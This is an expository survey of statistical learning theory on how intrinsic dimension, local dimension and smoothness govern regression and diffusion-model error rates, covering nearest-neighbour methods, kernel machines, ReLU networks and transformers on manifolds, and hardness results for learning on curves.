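This allows the dimension to vary from place to place. If a dataset consists of several manifolds, a query on a curve has the rate for d = 1 even if another part of the data fills ten dimensions. Vectors with at most d non-zero coordinates have local dimension d, since they lie on finitely many d-dimensional subspaces. A curve that winds until it nearly fills the space has local dimension 1 once the neighbourhoods are small enough to contain only one strand.

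The best k depends on d, though, so no single k suits a dataset whose dimension varies. Suppose σ = L = 1, a million examples lie on a two-dimensional surface, and another million fill a ten-dimensional region. Ignoring constants, the best k is 1,000 on the surface, where the noise term and the squared bias are both 0.001, and 10 in the ten-dimensional region, where both are 0.1. Using k = 10 everywhere would raise the noise term on the surface from 0.001 to 0.1, and using k = 1,000 everywhere would raise the squared bias in the ten-dimensional region from 0.1 to 0.25.

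People usually choose k by cross-validation, which tests each value on held-out examples, but Kpotufe points out that there is no reliable proxy for the error at a single query. Estimating the local dimension first is no easier, because the estimate would have to be exact to give an optimal rate. Kpotufe instead chooses k from the distances between the query and its neighbours. Let r_k be the distance from the query to its k-th nearest neighbour, let Δ be any number at least as large as the distance to its farthest example, and let θ be a factor representing the size of the noise, such as (log n)² for Gaussian noise. The procedure finds the largest k for which Δ²·θ/k is at least r_k². It then compares this k with k + 1 and keeps the one with the smaller θ/k + r_k².

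In low dimension the nearest neighbours are very close, so r_k² stays below the noise term until k is large. In high dimension even the first neighbours are far away, so the procedure stops at a small k. Kpotufe proves that the procedure attains the rate n^(-2/(2+d)), up to logarithmic factors, at every query, where d is the unknown local dimension.

The theorem requires the ball around the query to have a probability of at least 6·n^(-1/3), which is 6% for a million examples. The dimension in the bound is therefore that of a fairly large neighbourhood, and finer structure affects the bound only when n is larger. The procedure also ignores the labels, so it cannot adjust to how quickly the target varies near the query. As a result, its error bound grows as L², while the best possible error grows only as L^(2d/(2+d)).

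*A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) adapts the idea to a learner with labelled data from two different input distributions. Its method pools the nearest neighbours from both samples, with a separate k for each sample at each query.

### The lower bound on any metric space

Kpotufe also shows that the exponent 2/(2+d) does not depend on the shape of the space. For noise of variance 1, no method has a worst-case squared error below a constant times L^(2d/(2+d))·n^(-2/(2+d)). This lower bound holds for any metric space of diameter 1 whose input distribution expands evenly, meaning that shrinking a ball's radius by a factor s divides its probability by s^d, up to constant factors, everywhere and at every scale.

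The proof replaces the cells of the cube with a net, a set of points at least r apart such that every point of the space is within r of one of them, where r = (L²·n)^(-1/(2+d)). Each net point gets a tent of slope L/5 that points up or down at random. To predict well, the learner has to determine the direction of most tents. For each tent, it must decide which of two overlapping Gaussian distributions a set of noisy labels came from, and its probability of error stays above a constant. The proof analyses one tent at a time, so it does not need Fano's inequality.

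Because expansion is even in both directions, the net has about r^(-d) points. A one-sided condition would not ensure this. In the earlier example of two line segments, the worst-case expansion constant gives a dimension of about 10, but a learner can still predict at the rate for d = 1 on each segment.

Jiao and colleagues also note that, for a fixed input distribution, a support of dimension d does not by itself guarantee a matching lower bound, because nearly all the probability could sit on a simpler part of the support. They therefore suggest requiring every small ball of radius r to have probability of order r^d. The alternative is to take the worst case over input distributions as well as targets. Nakada and Imaizumi proved the lower bound n^(-2β/(2β+d)) in that setting, for supports of Minkowski dimension at most d.

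These results concern errors averaged over inputs. Jiang (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression*, bounds the largest error over all queries at once. For β up to 1 and data on a d-dimensional manifold, it is at most about

L·(k/n)^(β/d) + 2σ·√(D·log n/k)

which gives n^(-β/(2β+d)) up to logarithms, the best possible rate. The exponent contains only the manifold dimension, but the ambient dimension D remains in the noise term. It also appears in the condition on k, which has to be at least 256·D·log²(4/δ)·log n for the bound to hold with probability 1 − δ. The MNIST images of digits have 784 pixels, and there are 60,000 of them for training. At 95% confidence, the theorem would require more than 40 million neighbours, so it says nothing about a dataset of that size. For the average error at a single query, the noise term is just σ²/k, without the factor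 D.

### Average smoothness instead of worst-case smoothness

All the bounds so far use the target's Lipschitz constant, which is its largest slope, even if that slope occurs where data almost never fall. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) replaces this constant with an average slope. The local slope of f at x is the largest ratio of |f(x) − f(y)| to the distance between x and y, over all other points y. The average slope is the mean of the local slope over the input distribution. It never exceeds the Lipschitz constant and can be far smaller.

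Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski (2023), in *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness*, extend this to any β up to 1 by dividing the change in the function's value by the distance to the power β. Some of their examples use a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, for which the worst-case constant is infinite. If the inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and β = 1/2, the local slope at x is 1/√|x − 1/2|, and its average is about 2.8. For β = 1, the average is also infinite, so allowing β below 1 brings functions with jumps into the theory.

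For noiseless labels, Hanneke and colleagues prove that under average smoothness the average absolute error falls as n^(-β/(d+β)), up to logarithms, where d is the doubling dimension. Under worst-case smoothness, with constant L, the rate is n^(-β/d). For β = 1, using average smoothness slows the rate as much as adding one dimension, but it replaces L with a constant that can be much smaller. Suppose d = 10, n is a million, the largest slope is 100 and the average slope is 1. Ignoring other constants, the worst-case bound is 100·n^(-1/10), or about 25, which is useless for a function with values between 0 and 1. The average bound is n^(-1/11), or about 0.28.

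No method can avoid the extra β in the denominator. For the lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues put probability 1 − ε on one isolated point and spread the remaining ε over a net with spacing (ε/L)^(1/β), where L is now the allowed average slope. They label each net point 0 or 1 at random. The local slope at a net point is about L/ε, but the net has total probability ε, so the average slope is about L. The net has about (L/ε)^(d/β) points, and a learner has to see most of them to get its error below a constant times ε. Since only a fraction ε of the examples fall on the net, this takes about (L/ε)^(d/β)/ε examples.

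A learner that doesn't know the input distribution cannot check whether a function has a small average slope, so it cannot learn such functions by simply searching the class for the best fit. The algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues instead computes the largest slope between each training example and any other, sets aside a fraction of the examples with the steepest slopes, and extends the function smoothly from the rest. This works because the average slope measured on the sample is unlikely to exceed the true one by more than logarithmic factors, apart from a term that shrinks as 1/n.

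For noisy labels, they prove that the average absolute loss exceeds that of the best function in the class by about n^(-β/(d+2β)). The exponent matches the one for the typical error in the table, and the result requires no assumption about the noise. But the matching lower bound covers only the noiseless case, and the algorithm for noisy labels is not computationally efficient. It builds a large set of candidate functions from half the data and tests each on the other half. *Efficient Agnostic Learning with Average Smoothness* (2023) addresses shortcomings of this approach in the noisy case.

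### Locally adaptive networks

An average slope summarises a function whose roughness varies, but it does not determine how many neighbours to use at a particular query. A good neighbourhood is small where the target varies quickly and large where it is nearly flat. In the 1990s Oleg Lepski developed a way to choose the size from the labels. Lepski, Mammen and Spokoiny (1997), in *Optimal Spatial Adaptation to Inhomogeneous Smoothness*, used a variable neighbourhood size in kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted average of nearby labels, and obtained optimal rates over Besov classes.

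The procedure compares predictions from neighbourhoods of increasing size. Predictions from small neighbourhoods have little bias, so they differ from one another only because of noise. Once a neighbourhood is large enough for the bias to matter, its prediction differs from the earlier ones by more than noise would cause. The learner uses the largest neighbourhood whose prediction still agrees, within the noise, with those of all the smaller ones.

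Banerjee and Sarkar (2026), in *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, train a separate small network for each query on its k nearest examples, using Lepski's idea to choose k from a grid of doubling sizes. If the target has smoothness β ≤ 1 near the query and the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold, the squared error at the query is at most about n^(-2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. The method needs neither β nor d as an input, and both can vary across the data.

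A single bump is enough to prove the lower bound on the error at one query. A bump of width h and height h^β at the query covers a region of probability about h^d, so n labels contain about n·h^(2β+d) of information about whether the bump is there. When this is below a constant, no learner can reliably detect the bump, and the squared error is at least about h^(2β). The largest h that meets this condition gives the same exponent.

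In theory, the network has no better rate than a plain average. This is because the smoothness β is at most 1, and the proof bounds the network's approximation error by comparing the target with a constant on each neighbourhood. Banerjee and Sarkar also credit Kpotufe and Garg (2013) with a kernel method that adapts to both local smoothness and local dimension. The new element is the use of a network as the local model, and only experiments can show whether it helps.

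Their motivating example is the Doppler function, a wave on the interval from 0 to 1 that oscillates faster towards zero. With 1,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 0.1, a single network with 16 hidden units trained on all the data smoothed out the fast oscillations and had a median squared error of 0.023 over 50 datasets. Small networks trained on the five examples nearest each query had a median of 0.003, and choosing the number of neighbours k separately for each query reduced it further. However, the theorem does not explain this gain. The Doppler function is Lipschitz everywhere, so β = 1 at every query. Only the slope varies, from about 190 near zero to at most 10 in the right half, and the theorem uses one bound on the slope for the whole interval.

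The method had mixed results in Banerjee and Sarkar's simulations, which they describe as showing that it dominates its competitors. On four one-dimensional test functions with 10,000 examples, the local networks with two of the four activation functions had a lower median error than every fully connected network trained on all the data. Among all the methods, a local network was best on only one function. Trend filtering, which fits a piecewise polynomial, was best on two, and fitting a straight line in each neighbourhood was best on the other.

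In simulations with 2,000 examples from a three-dimensional manifold in 30 dimensions, no local network had the lowest median error on any of the four targets. Trend filtering on a nearest-neighbour graph was best on two targets, and a network trained on all the data was best or tied for best on the other two. On the Doppler variant, every local network was worse than every competitor. Each local network had 161 parameters and trained on between 10 and 320 neighbours with no weight penalty, so many of them had more parameters than examples. Each design used a single sample size, so the simulations do not test the exponent.

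## What does assuming a manifold add to assuming a low covering dimension?

Assuming a manifold barely improves the exponent. With noisy labels and a target of smoothness β, the squared error falls as n^(-2β/(2β+d)) when the inputs lie on a smooth d-dimensional manifold. It falls at the same rate, up to logarithms or an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, when about ε^(-d) balls of radius ε cover the inputs, even if the inputs form a fractal. A manifold does add local coordinates, which define derivatives along the data. They also let a learner work with d variables in each neighbourhood instead of all D input variables, which shrinks some of the constants.

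### Ordering the assumptions

Low Minkowski dimension is the weakest of the usual assumptions, since it limits only the number of small balls needed to cover the support. Low doubling dimension limits that number at every location and scale, so it implies low Minkowski dimension. A doubling measure also restricts how the probability spreads over the support. Its regularity dimension is essentially the smallest d for which shrinking any ball by a factor s divides its probability by at most a constant times s^d. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019) cites a lemma that the Minkowski dimension of the support never exceeds the regularity dimension.

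A compact smooth manifold is the strongest assumption if the inputs have a density on it that is bounded above and away from zero, because their distribution is then a doubling measure of regularity dimension d. Without the density condition, the distribution may not be doubling. For example, inputs on the segment [0, 1] with density proportional to e^(-1/x) lie on a smooth manifold, but halving the radius of a ball centered at zero divides its probability by a factor that grows without bound as the ball shrinks.

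Hamm and Steinwart survey what earlier methods achieved under each assumption:

- Under low Minkowski dimension, k-nearest-neighbour regression has the rate n^(-2β/(2β+d)) for β up to 1, if the learner knows β and d.
- Under low doubling dimension, a tree that predicts one average per cell learns Lipschitz targets at the rate n^(-2/(2+k)), where k is at most proportional to d·log d.
- Under a doubling measure, k-nearest-neighbour and kernel regression both adapt to d.
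- On a manifold, fitting a linear function in each neighbourhood gives n^(-4/(4+d)) for twice-differentiable targets, and Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian relative of kernel regression, has the usual exponent for β up to 2.

In this list, only the manifold results go beyond β = 1, but two later results show that a learner can exploit higher smoothness without a manifold.

### What smoothness means without a manifold

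For β up to 1, Hölder smoothness only compares a function's values at two points, so it makes sense on any set with a distance. Above 1, it involves derivatives, which need coordinates. On a manifold, charts provide these coordinates. A chart is a patch of the manifold together with a continuous one-to-one map from the patch to d-dimensional space. A function on the manifold is twice differentiable if it is twice differentiable in the coordinates of every chart. The choice of charts does not matter, because wherever two charts overlap, a smooth map converts one chart's coordinates into the other's.

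A fractal has no such charts, so Nakada and Imaizumi take derivatives in the surrounding D-dimensional cube, and Hamm and Steinwart's condition covers every target that extends smoothly to a thin neighbourhood of the data. Hamm and Steinwart point out that on a compact smooth manifold this excludes no k-times continuously differentiable target, since Whitney's extension theorem extends any such function to a neighbourhood of the manifold.

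The extension can be much steeper than the original, though. Suppose a curve runs out for a length of 1 and returns alongside itself, 0.01 away, and the target at each point is the distance from the start along the curve. The slope along the curve is 1. But the two ends are 0.01 apart and have values of 0 and about 2, so any extension to the plane has a slope of at least about 200 somewhere. The reach of this curve is at most 0.005, and a larger reach would prevent the curve from coming back this close to itself.

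Smoothness above 1 can also be useful on a fractal. Nakada and Imaizumi's example, the Koch curve, is made by repeatedly replacing the middle third of every segment with two sides of a small triangle. Each round turns a segment into four pieces a third as long, so the dimension is log 4/log 3, or about 1.26. Let the target be the fraction of the way along the curve, counting the four pieces of each segment equally. Points a distance r apart differ in this fraction by at most a constant times r^1.26. By Whitney's theorem, the target extends to a function on the plane with smoothness β = 1.26, whose slope is zero everywhere on the curve. The exponent 2β/(2β+d) is then 2/3, the same as for a Lipschitz function on a line segment. We would expect this, because straightening the curve turns the target into such a function.

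### Building a network chart by chart

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks*, show how charts lead to a rate for neural networks. They consider ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero, and construct one that approximates any sufficiently smooth function on a given manifold:

1. Cover the manifold with finitely many balls whose radius is less than half the reach. Each ball then cuts out a patch that is a bent copy of a d-dimensional ball.
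2. Project each patch onto the tangent plane at its centre, and rescale the result to fit in a d-dimensional unit cube. This is a linear map, which a single layer can compute.
3. For each input, compute the squared distance to every centre, and convert it into a switch that is 1 well inside the ball and 0 outside it.
4. Split the target into one piece per chart, using smooth weights that add up to 1 at every point and vanish outside their own chart (a partition of unity). In the chart's coordinates, each piece is an ordinary smooth function of d variables, which the network approximates with Taylor polynomials.
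5. Multiply each chart's approximation by its switch, and add up the products.

The network needs the switches because projection works only near a chart's centre. Flattening a globe onto the plane of the equator sends both poles to the same point, so a network without switches would mix up their values.

ReLU networks compute the squares and products in these steps approximately. A sum of sawtooth functions approximates x². Each additional layer can double the number of teeth, so an accuracy of ε takes about log(1/ε) layers. The network then gets products from squares using ab = ((a+b)² − (a−b)²)/4.

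To reach accuracy ε, the network needs about ε^(-d/β)·log(1/ε) parameters, plus about D·log(1/ε) + D·log D to read the input. Chen and colleagues use the example of ImageNet photographs, which have D = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. For β = 2 and ε = 0.1, a construction that ignores the manifold needs about 10^75,264 parameters. If the photographs lay on a ten-dimensional manifold, the count would be about 2.4 million, ignoring constants, and most of those parameters would be used to read the input.

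To get a learning rate from this, we can balance two errors. A network with W parameters can approximate the target to within about W^(-β/d), which contributes W^(-2β/d) to the squared error. Fitting W parameters to n noisy labels contributes about W/n. The two are equal when W is about n^(d/(2β+d)), and the squared error is then

n^(-2β/(2β+d))

up to a factor of log³ n. With d = 10, β = 2 and a million examples, W is about 19,000 and each error is about 0.019.

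*Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2019) independently obtained the same rate, also with a factor of log³ n. Its network computes an input's coordinates in each chart, evaluates the target as a function of those coordinates, and combines the charts with a partition of unity. The coordinate maps can be curved, such as an angle on a circle, so the network has to approximate them too. They are functions of D variables, and approximating one with smoothness γ to within ε takes about ε^(-D/γ) parameters. To keep this within the ε^(-d/β) needed for the target, γ must be at least βD/d. For D = 1,000, d = 10 and β = 2, that means 200 derivatives. Chen and colleagues avoid this requirement because their projections are linear and their switches use only squared distances.

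The composition also helps when the target does not depend on all of the input. Schmidt-Hieber considers inputs that combine a point on a manifold with a vector that ranges over a ball in m dimensions and has no effect on the target. The Minkowski dimension of such data is d + m, not the full ambient dimension given in the paper. Suppose 20 pixels of random clutter accompany each turntable photograph. The data then have dimension 21, but a network that learns to extract only the angle still has the rate for d = 1.

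### The same rate from cubes

Nakada and Imaizumi replace the charts with small cubes in the ambient space. If the support has Minkowski dimension below d, at most about s^(-d) cubes of side s intersect it, and the network only needs to approximate the target on those cubes. On each one, it uses a Taylor polynomial in all D coordinates, multiplied by a bump function that equals 1 on the cube and falls to zero just outside it.

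Gluing the cubes together is the hard part because neighbouring bumps overlap. Correcting the overlaps one after another would make the network deeper as the cubes shrink. Nakada and Imaizumi instead sort the cubes into groups so that no two bumps in the same group overlap. The network adds up the bumps within each group and takes the largest of the group totals. We can assume the target is positive, since adding a constant makes any bounded target positive. At any input, each group total is then zero, a good approximation of the target, or a reduced version of such an approximation, so the largest total is close to the target. The number of groups depends only on D, and the depth does not grow with n.

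The errors balance as before, so for any d strictly above the Minkowski dimension, the network that best fits the training labels has a squared error of at most a constant times n^(-2β/(2β+d))·(1 + log n)², with high probability, for large n. A compact smooth manifold's Minkowski dimension equals its manifold dimension, so the theorem for cubes also covers such manifolds. Chen and colleagues do remark, however, that the two dimensions are different notions and that neither implies the other.

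The dimension D now affects the number of Taylor coefficients for each cube instead of the exponent. For β = 3, the Taylor polynomials have degree 2. Such a polynomial has 308,505 coefficients as a function of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, but only 105 as a function of the coordinates on a 13-dimensional manifold. Neither number depends on n, so the rate is the same in both cases.

The k-nearest-neighbour result that Hamm and Steinwart report needs only a covering condition when β is at most 1. Nakada and Imaizumi therefore overstate their case when they present their theorem as evidence of an advantage of neural networks, on the grounds that other adaptive methods need a manifold or a doubling measure. In a simulation with D = 5, up to 300 examples and a support that is not a manifold, networks had lower errors than nearest neighbours and kernel regression. But the target had β = 1,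 for which k-nearest neighbours attains the same exponent as networks. The target was also a sum of functions of single coordinates, a structure that networks can exploit but neighbourhood averages can't.

Hamm and Steinwart prove the rate for support vector machines with Gaussian kernels, which for squared loss are the same as kernel ridge regression. The prediction is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps of width w centred on the training inputs, and a penalty λ limits the size of the fitted function. Leaving out constants, their bound on the excess risk is

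λ·w^(-D) + w^(2β) + w^(-d)·(log n)^(D+1)/n

The middle term is the error from smoothing over a distance w. In the last term, w^(-d) is the number of balls of radius w needed to cover the data, so w acts like the size of a cube or a neighbourhood. These two terms balance, up to the logarithm, at w = n^(-1/(2β+d)), which gives the usual exponent for every β. The ambient dimension in the first term does not affect the exponent, because λ can be a very small power of n and this changes the last term only by a constant factor.

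The learner does not have to know β or d. Hamm and Steinwart prove that choosing w and λ from a grid with held-out data gives the same rate whenever d is at least 1, and that the number of grid values needs to grow only logarithmically with n. Unlike the best-fitting network, the kernel predictor is easy to compute, because its training problem is convex.

Assuming a manifold did not always help in earlier proofs. For Gaussian support vector machines on a smooth manifold, the previous bound for β = 1 fell as n^(-1/(8+4d)), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 10, that is about n^(-0.02), while Hamm and Steinwart obtain about n^(-0.17) from the weaker covering assumption.

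### Transformers on a manifold

Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, extend the chart construction to transformers, the architecture of most language models. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors, called tokens, and its attention heads combine information from different tokens. In this theorem, the tokens hold the coordinates of a single input vector. The data lie on a compact manifold with positive reach, the target has smoothness β ≤ 1 and the labels contain no noise. For the transformer that best fits the training labels, the expected squared error is at most about

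D·d²·n^(-2β/(2β+d))

times the number of charts, up to logarithms and other constants.

The network has about log d blocks regardless of the accuracy required. Havrilla and Liao count this as an advantage over ReLU networks, whose depth grows like log(1/ε). On a manifold, though, the feed-forward layers inside each block still have a depth of about log(1/ε). The numbers of tokens and attention heads both grow as d·n^(d/(2β+d)). For d = 10, β = 1 and a million examples, that is about a million of each, far from any transformer in use.

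The exponent could also be better, because the theorem's setting has no noise, and without noise the squared error can fall as n^(-2β/d). For d = 10 and β = 1, the exponent could be 0.20 instead of 0.17. Havrilla and Liao use the exponent 2/(2+d) to predict the learning curves of language models, which also assumes that the theorem carries over to text.

### What stays in the constants

The table compares the five regression theorems. Each has the rate n^(-2β/(2β+d)), multiplied by the factors in the last column.

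| Result | Inputs | Target | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakada and Imaizumi | Minkowski dimension below d | any β, on the ambient cube | (1 + log n)²; a power of D that grows with d and β |
| Hamm and Steinwart | N(ε) ≤ C·ε^(-d) | any β, near the data | (log n)^(D+1), or (log n)^(d+1) on a smooth manifold |
| Chen and colleagues | manifold with positive reach | β > 1, on the manifold | log³ n; log D, reach and volume |
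| Schmidt-Hieber | manifold with smooth coordinate maps | any β, on the ambient space | log³ n; D and the charts |
| Havrilla and Liao | manifold with positive reach | β ≤ 1, no noise | D·d², the number of charts, logarithms |

These factors can be enormous. Nakada and Imaizumi describe their constants as polynomial in D, which is true for fixed d and β, but the number of parameters, W, includes a factor of D^d. With D = 784 and d = 13, the lowest of their three estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension, that factor is about 4 × 10^37. It multiplies the W/n term in the bound, so for β = 2 the bound on the squared error falls below 1 only at around 10^160 examples.

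The clearest gain from assuming a manifold is in the logarithms of Hamm and Steinwart's bound. For the same D, d and β, and ignoring all other constants, the factor without a manifold is (log n)^785, which outweighs n^(-4/17) until n is about 10^15,000. On a smooth manifold the factor is (log n)^14, which outweighs n^(-4/17) only until n is about 10^151. Neither bound is informative for a dataset of 60,000 images. Havrilla and Liao's bound for the same D and d with β = 1 is above 30,000 at that size, even without counting the charts.

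The number of charts depends on the manifold's reach and volume (length for a curve, area for a surface). The charts must have a radius below half the reach, and for fixed d their number is at most proportional to the volume divided by the dth power of the radius. If the manifold bends twice as sharply, halving its reach, the number can grow by a factor of 2^d, or 1,024 for d = 10. A curve of length 10 with a reach of 0.01 needs at least about a thousand charts. Under a covering assumption, the constant C plays a similar role because it also grows with the volume.

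### Learning a distribution instead of a function

Two results from 2026 make the same comparison for diffusion models, which generate new samples that resemble their training data. Training adds Gaussian noise of varying strength to the examples, and a network learns the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. The model generates a sample by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step with the learned score. The natural measure of error is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of generated samples and the data distribution.

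Fu, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds*, assume a compact smooth manifold with positive reach and d > 2, on which the data have a density of smoothness β that is bounded away from zero. The expected Wasserstein distance is then at most about

n^(-(β+1)/(d+2β))

up to logarithms and geometric constants. For d = 10, the exponent is 0.17 for β = 1 and 0.30 for β = 5, and it approaches 1/2 as β grows. As β goes to zero it approaches 1/d, the exponent for the distance between a random sample and its population.

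The bound also has a factor of D raised to a power proportional to d. Fu and colleagues compare this with two earlier results for the same kind of manifold. Tang and Yang's bound has the same exponent of n but a factor of e^D, which is about 10^340 for D = 784. Azangulov and colleagues reduced the factor to about √D, or 28, but their exponent is worse by an arbitrarily small amount, and their procedure first fits local linear models to the data. When little noise remains, the score mostly points towards the nearest point on the manifold, and approximating this projection as a general function of D variables takes a very large network. Fu and colleagues instead construct a network that starts from fixed anchor points on the manifold and improves the d local coordinates by repeated linear corrections.

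Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, assume only that the data have a finite moment of some order q > 2, which limits the tails. They don't assume a manifold or a density. For any p between 1 and q, they bound the Wasserstein-p distance, which averages the p-th power of the distance moved, by about n^(-1/d), where d is any number above the (p,q)-Wasserstein dimension. This dimension extends Weed and Bach's upper dimension to unbounded data. Like the upper dimension, it gives little weight to rare but complicated parts of the data, and it never exceeds the Minkowski dimension when the Minkowski dimension is above 2p.

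Assuming only a low covering dimension gives a weaker conclusion. A generator that returns a randomly chosen training example satisfies the same bound, because Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the sample itself is within about n^(-1/d) of the population. They train the score network to match the noisy version of the sample, and stop generation while noise of standard deviation about n^(-1/d) remains. The bound is therefore consistent with a model that has memorised its training data and blurs them slightly. Chakraborty and colleagues call the bound the sharpest known for diffusion models, including on manifolds. But for a density with β > 0 on a manifold of dimension above 2, (β+1)/(d+2β) is larger than 1/d, so assuming a manifold and a smooth density gives a better exponent. The network size in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem also grows as a power of n that increases with D, whereas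 in Fu and colleagues' theorem the power is d/(d+2β).

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained diffusion models on synthetic photographs from an image generator, varying either 10 or 100 of the generator's 128 input coordinates. They used 1,000 to 10,000 training images. At every sample size, the models trained on images with 10 varying coordinates produced samples closer to the held-out images, as measured by a standard image-quality score. This score is not a Wasserstein distance between the images themselves, so the experiment supports a role for dimension but does not test the exponent.

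### A smooth curve that is hard to learn

The network theorems for regression assume that the learner finds the network that best fits the training labels, which Schmidt-Hieber calls extremely hard, if not infeasible, to compute. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) prove that assuming a manifold with low dimension and bounded curvature is not enough to make the computation feasible, even for data on a curve.

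A smooth curve inside the D-dimensional unit cube can pass close to exponentially many of the cube's corners by following a Gray code, a list of binary strings in which each string differs from the one before in a single place. A random point on such a curve looks almost like a string of random bits. The target functions are parities, which indicate whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the positions is odd or even. A network with one hidden layer and width proportional to D can compute them on the curve.

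The hardness result concerns algorithms that learn through statistical queries. In each query, the algorithm chooses a function of the input and label and receives its average, correct only up to a fixed tolerance. Gradient descent fits this description because a gradient is an average over the data. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all bit strings, so they are uncorrelated, and the answer to any one query is nearly the same for almost all parities. Each query can therefore rule out only a few of them. Kiani and colleagues prove that if the reach grows more slowly than √D, the number of queries needed for a small error grows exponentially in a power of D.

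Some algorithms do not rely on averages. For instance, one could find a parity from exact random bits and noiseless labels by solving a system of linear equations. Kiani and colleagues therefore also prove, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can learn this class of networks on such curves.

This does not contradict the rates for d = 1, because their constant depends on the curve's length. The curve can visit on the order of 2^D corners while its reach stays fixed as D grows, so covering it takes at least about that many small balls. The fast rate begins only when n is larger than that.

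A bound on volume removes the obstacle. When the volume is polynomial in D and the distribution is not too uneven, a number of examples polynomial in D is enough to have one near almost every new input. Kiani and colleagues show that whenever polynomially many examples are enough for this, copying the label of a nearby example learns any network of fixed depth with polynomially bounded width and weights. The proof uses the nearest-example argument again. The product of the layers' norms bounds the target's Lipschitz constant by a polynomial in D, so the examples have to be closer together by that factor, which for fixed d increases the number needed by a factor polynomial in D.

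A polynomial number of examples can still be impractical, because d is in the exponent. If the Lipschitz constant is D and the desired error is 0.1, covering a ten-dimensional manifold of moderate volume takes about (10·D)^10 examples. For D = 100 that is 10^30, about as many as the 2^100 corners on the hard curve. The two counts differ greatly only for larger D. For D = 1,000, the manifold takes about 10^40 examples, while the curve has about 10^301 corners.

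A large enough reach is sufficient to bound a manifold's volume. The diagonal of the unit cube has length √D, so a manifold whose reach is much greater than √D cannot turn back on itself inside the cube. Kiani and colleagues prove that the volume is at most polynomial in D when the reach grows faster than √D, but they leave open the case where it grows at the same rate as √D.

They also trained networks on both kinds of data. On a ten-dimensional sphere, 1,000 examples were enough for a low test error at every ambient dimension they tried. On the hard curve with a reach of 0.5, networks larger than the target learned the parity only when the ambient dimension was small, even with fresh examples at every step.

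## What happens when the data are only approximately low-dimensional?

The rates so far apply to inputs that lie exactly on a low-dimensional set, but measured data are noisy. Noise makes little difference while it is much smaller than the gaps between examples, even though it can raise the Minkowski dimension to D. For example, a camera sensor adds a small random error to every pixel, so the turntable photographs scatter around their curve in all million directions. If these errors have a density, the support contains tiny D-dimensional balls, and its Minkowski dimension is D = 1,000,000. The corresponding rate of n^(-1/1,000,000) would be too slow to be useful, but Minkowski dimension describes only the limit of very small balls.

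### A thickened cube

Suppose the inputs are uniform on a d-dimensional unit cube that has a thickness of σ in each of the other D − d directions. (Here σ is a thickness, not the size of the label noise.) As before, we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate and cut the set into cells of side ε. If ε is at least σ, one cell spans the whole thickness, so about ε^(-d) cells are enough. If ε is smaller, each thin direction needs σ/ε cells, and the count is about

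ε^(-d)·(σ/ε)^(D−d)

The table shows the count for d = 2, D = 10 and σ = 0.01.

| Side of the cells | Flat square | Thickened square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.005 | 40,000 | 10 million |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 10^14 |

The distance to the nearest example therefore falls as n^(-1/d) until it reaches σ, which takes about σ^(-d) examples, or 10,000 here. After that it falls as n^(-1/D), so halving it takes 1,024 times as many examples instead of 4 times as many. With a million examples the distance is about 0.006, compared with 0.001 for the flat square.

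For a target with Lipschitz constant L, the slow phase starts when the error is about Lσ, which may already be small enough. Label noise delays the slow phase further, because the learner then averages over a neighbourhood wider than the gap between examples. With L = 1 and label noise of variance 1, the best neighbourhood has a radius of about n^(-1/(2+d)). For d = 2, this radius shrinks to 0.01 only at about 10^8 examples.

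The choice of distance also matters. Under Euclidean distance, the noise in the thin directions adds up, and noise alone typically separates two inputs by σ·√((D−d)/6). With 600 thin directions and σ = 0.01, this is 0.1, so the fast phase ends at about 100 examples instead of 10,000. The turntable photographs are less affected. If turning the object changes most pixels, the distance between clean photographs also grows like √D, and the effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the change in a typical pixel.

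### A dimension for each sample size

Weed and Bach prove a general version for the Wasserstein distance between a sample and its population, which equals the largest gap between training and test averages over 1-Lipschitz functions. They define the dimension at scale ε as log N(ε)/log(1/ε), without taking a limit, and they leave out a fraction ε of the probability when counting balls. For a sample of size n, they then choose ε to make the larger of two numbers as small as possible:

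- the highest dimension at any scale between ε and 1/9;
- log n/log(1/ε), the dimension of a space that n balls of size ε would just cover.

The result is d_n. If d_n is above 2 and the space has diameter at most 1, the expected distance is at most

27·(2 + 1/(3^(d_n/2 − 1) − 1))·n^(-1/d_n)

Only scales coarser than the chosen ε affect this bound. For a thickened cube with d = 3, D = 10 and σ = 0.01, d_n is about 3 for up to a million examples, 3.9 for a billion and 4.6 for a trillion. d_n approaches 10 slowly because it averages over all the scales reached so far, including the coarse ones where the cube looks three-dimensional. But the constant is about 91 at d_n = 3, so the bound drops below the trivial value of 1 only at about 750,000 examples, shortly before the fast phase ends.

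The theorem also covers data within a distance ε of any set S that can be covered by at most (3t)^(-d) balls of diameter t at small scales t. The n^(-1/d) rate then holds up to n = (3ε)^(-d), which is 37 million for d = 3 and ε = 0.001. If the data are only concentrated near S, with Gaussian-like tails of width σ, the same rate holds until n is roughly σ^(-d), but a logarithmic factor and a constant lower this limit considerably. For d = 3 and σ = 0.001, σ^(-d) is a billion, but the guarantee ends at about 720,000 examples.

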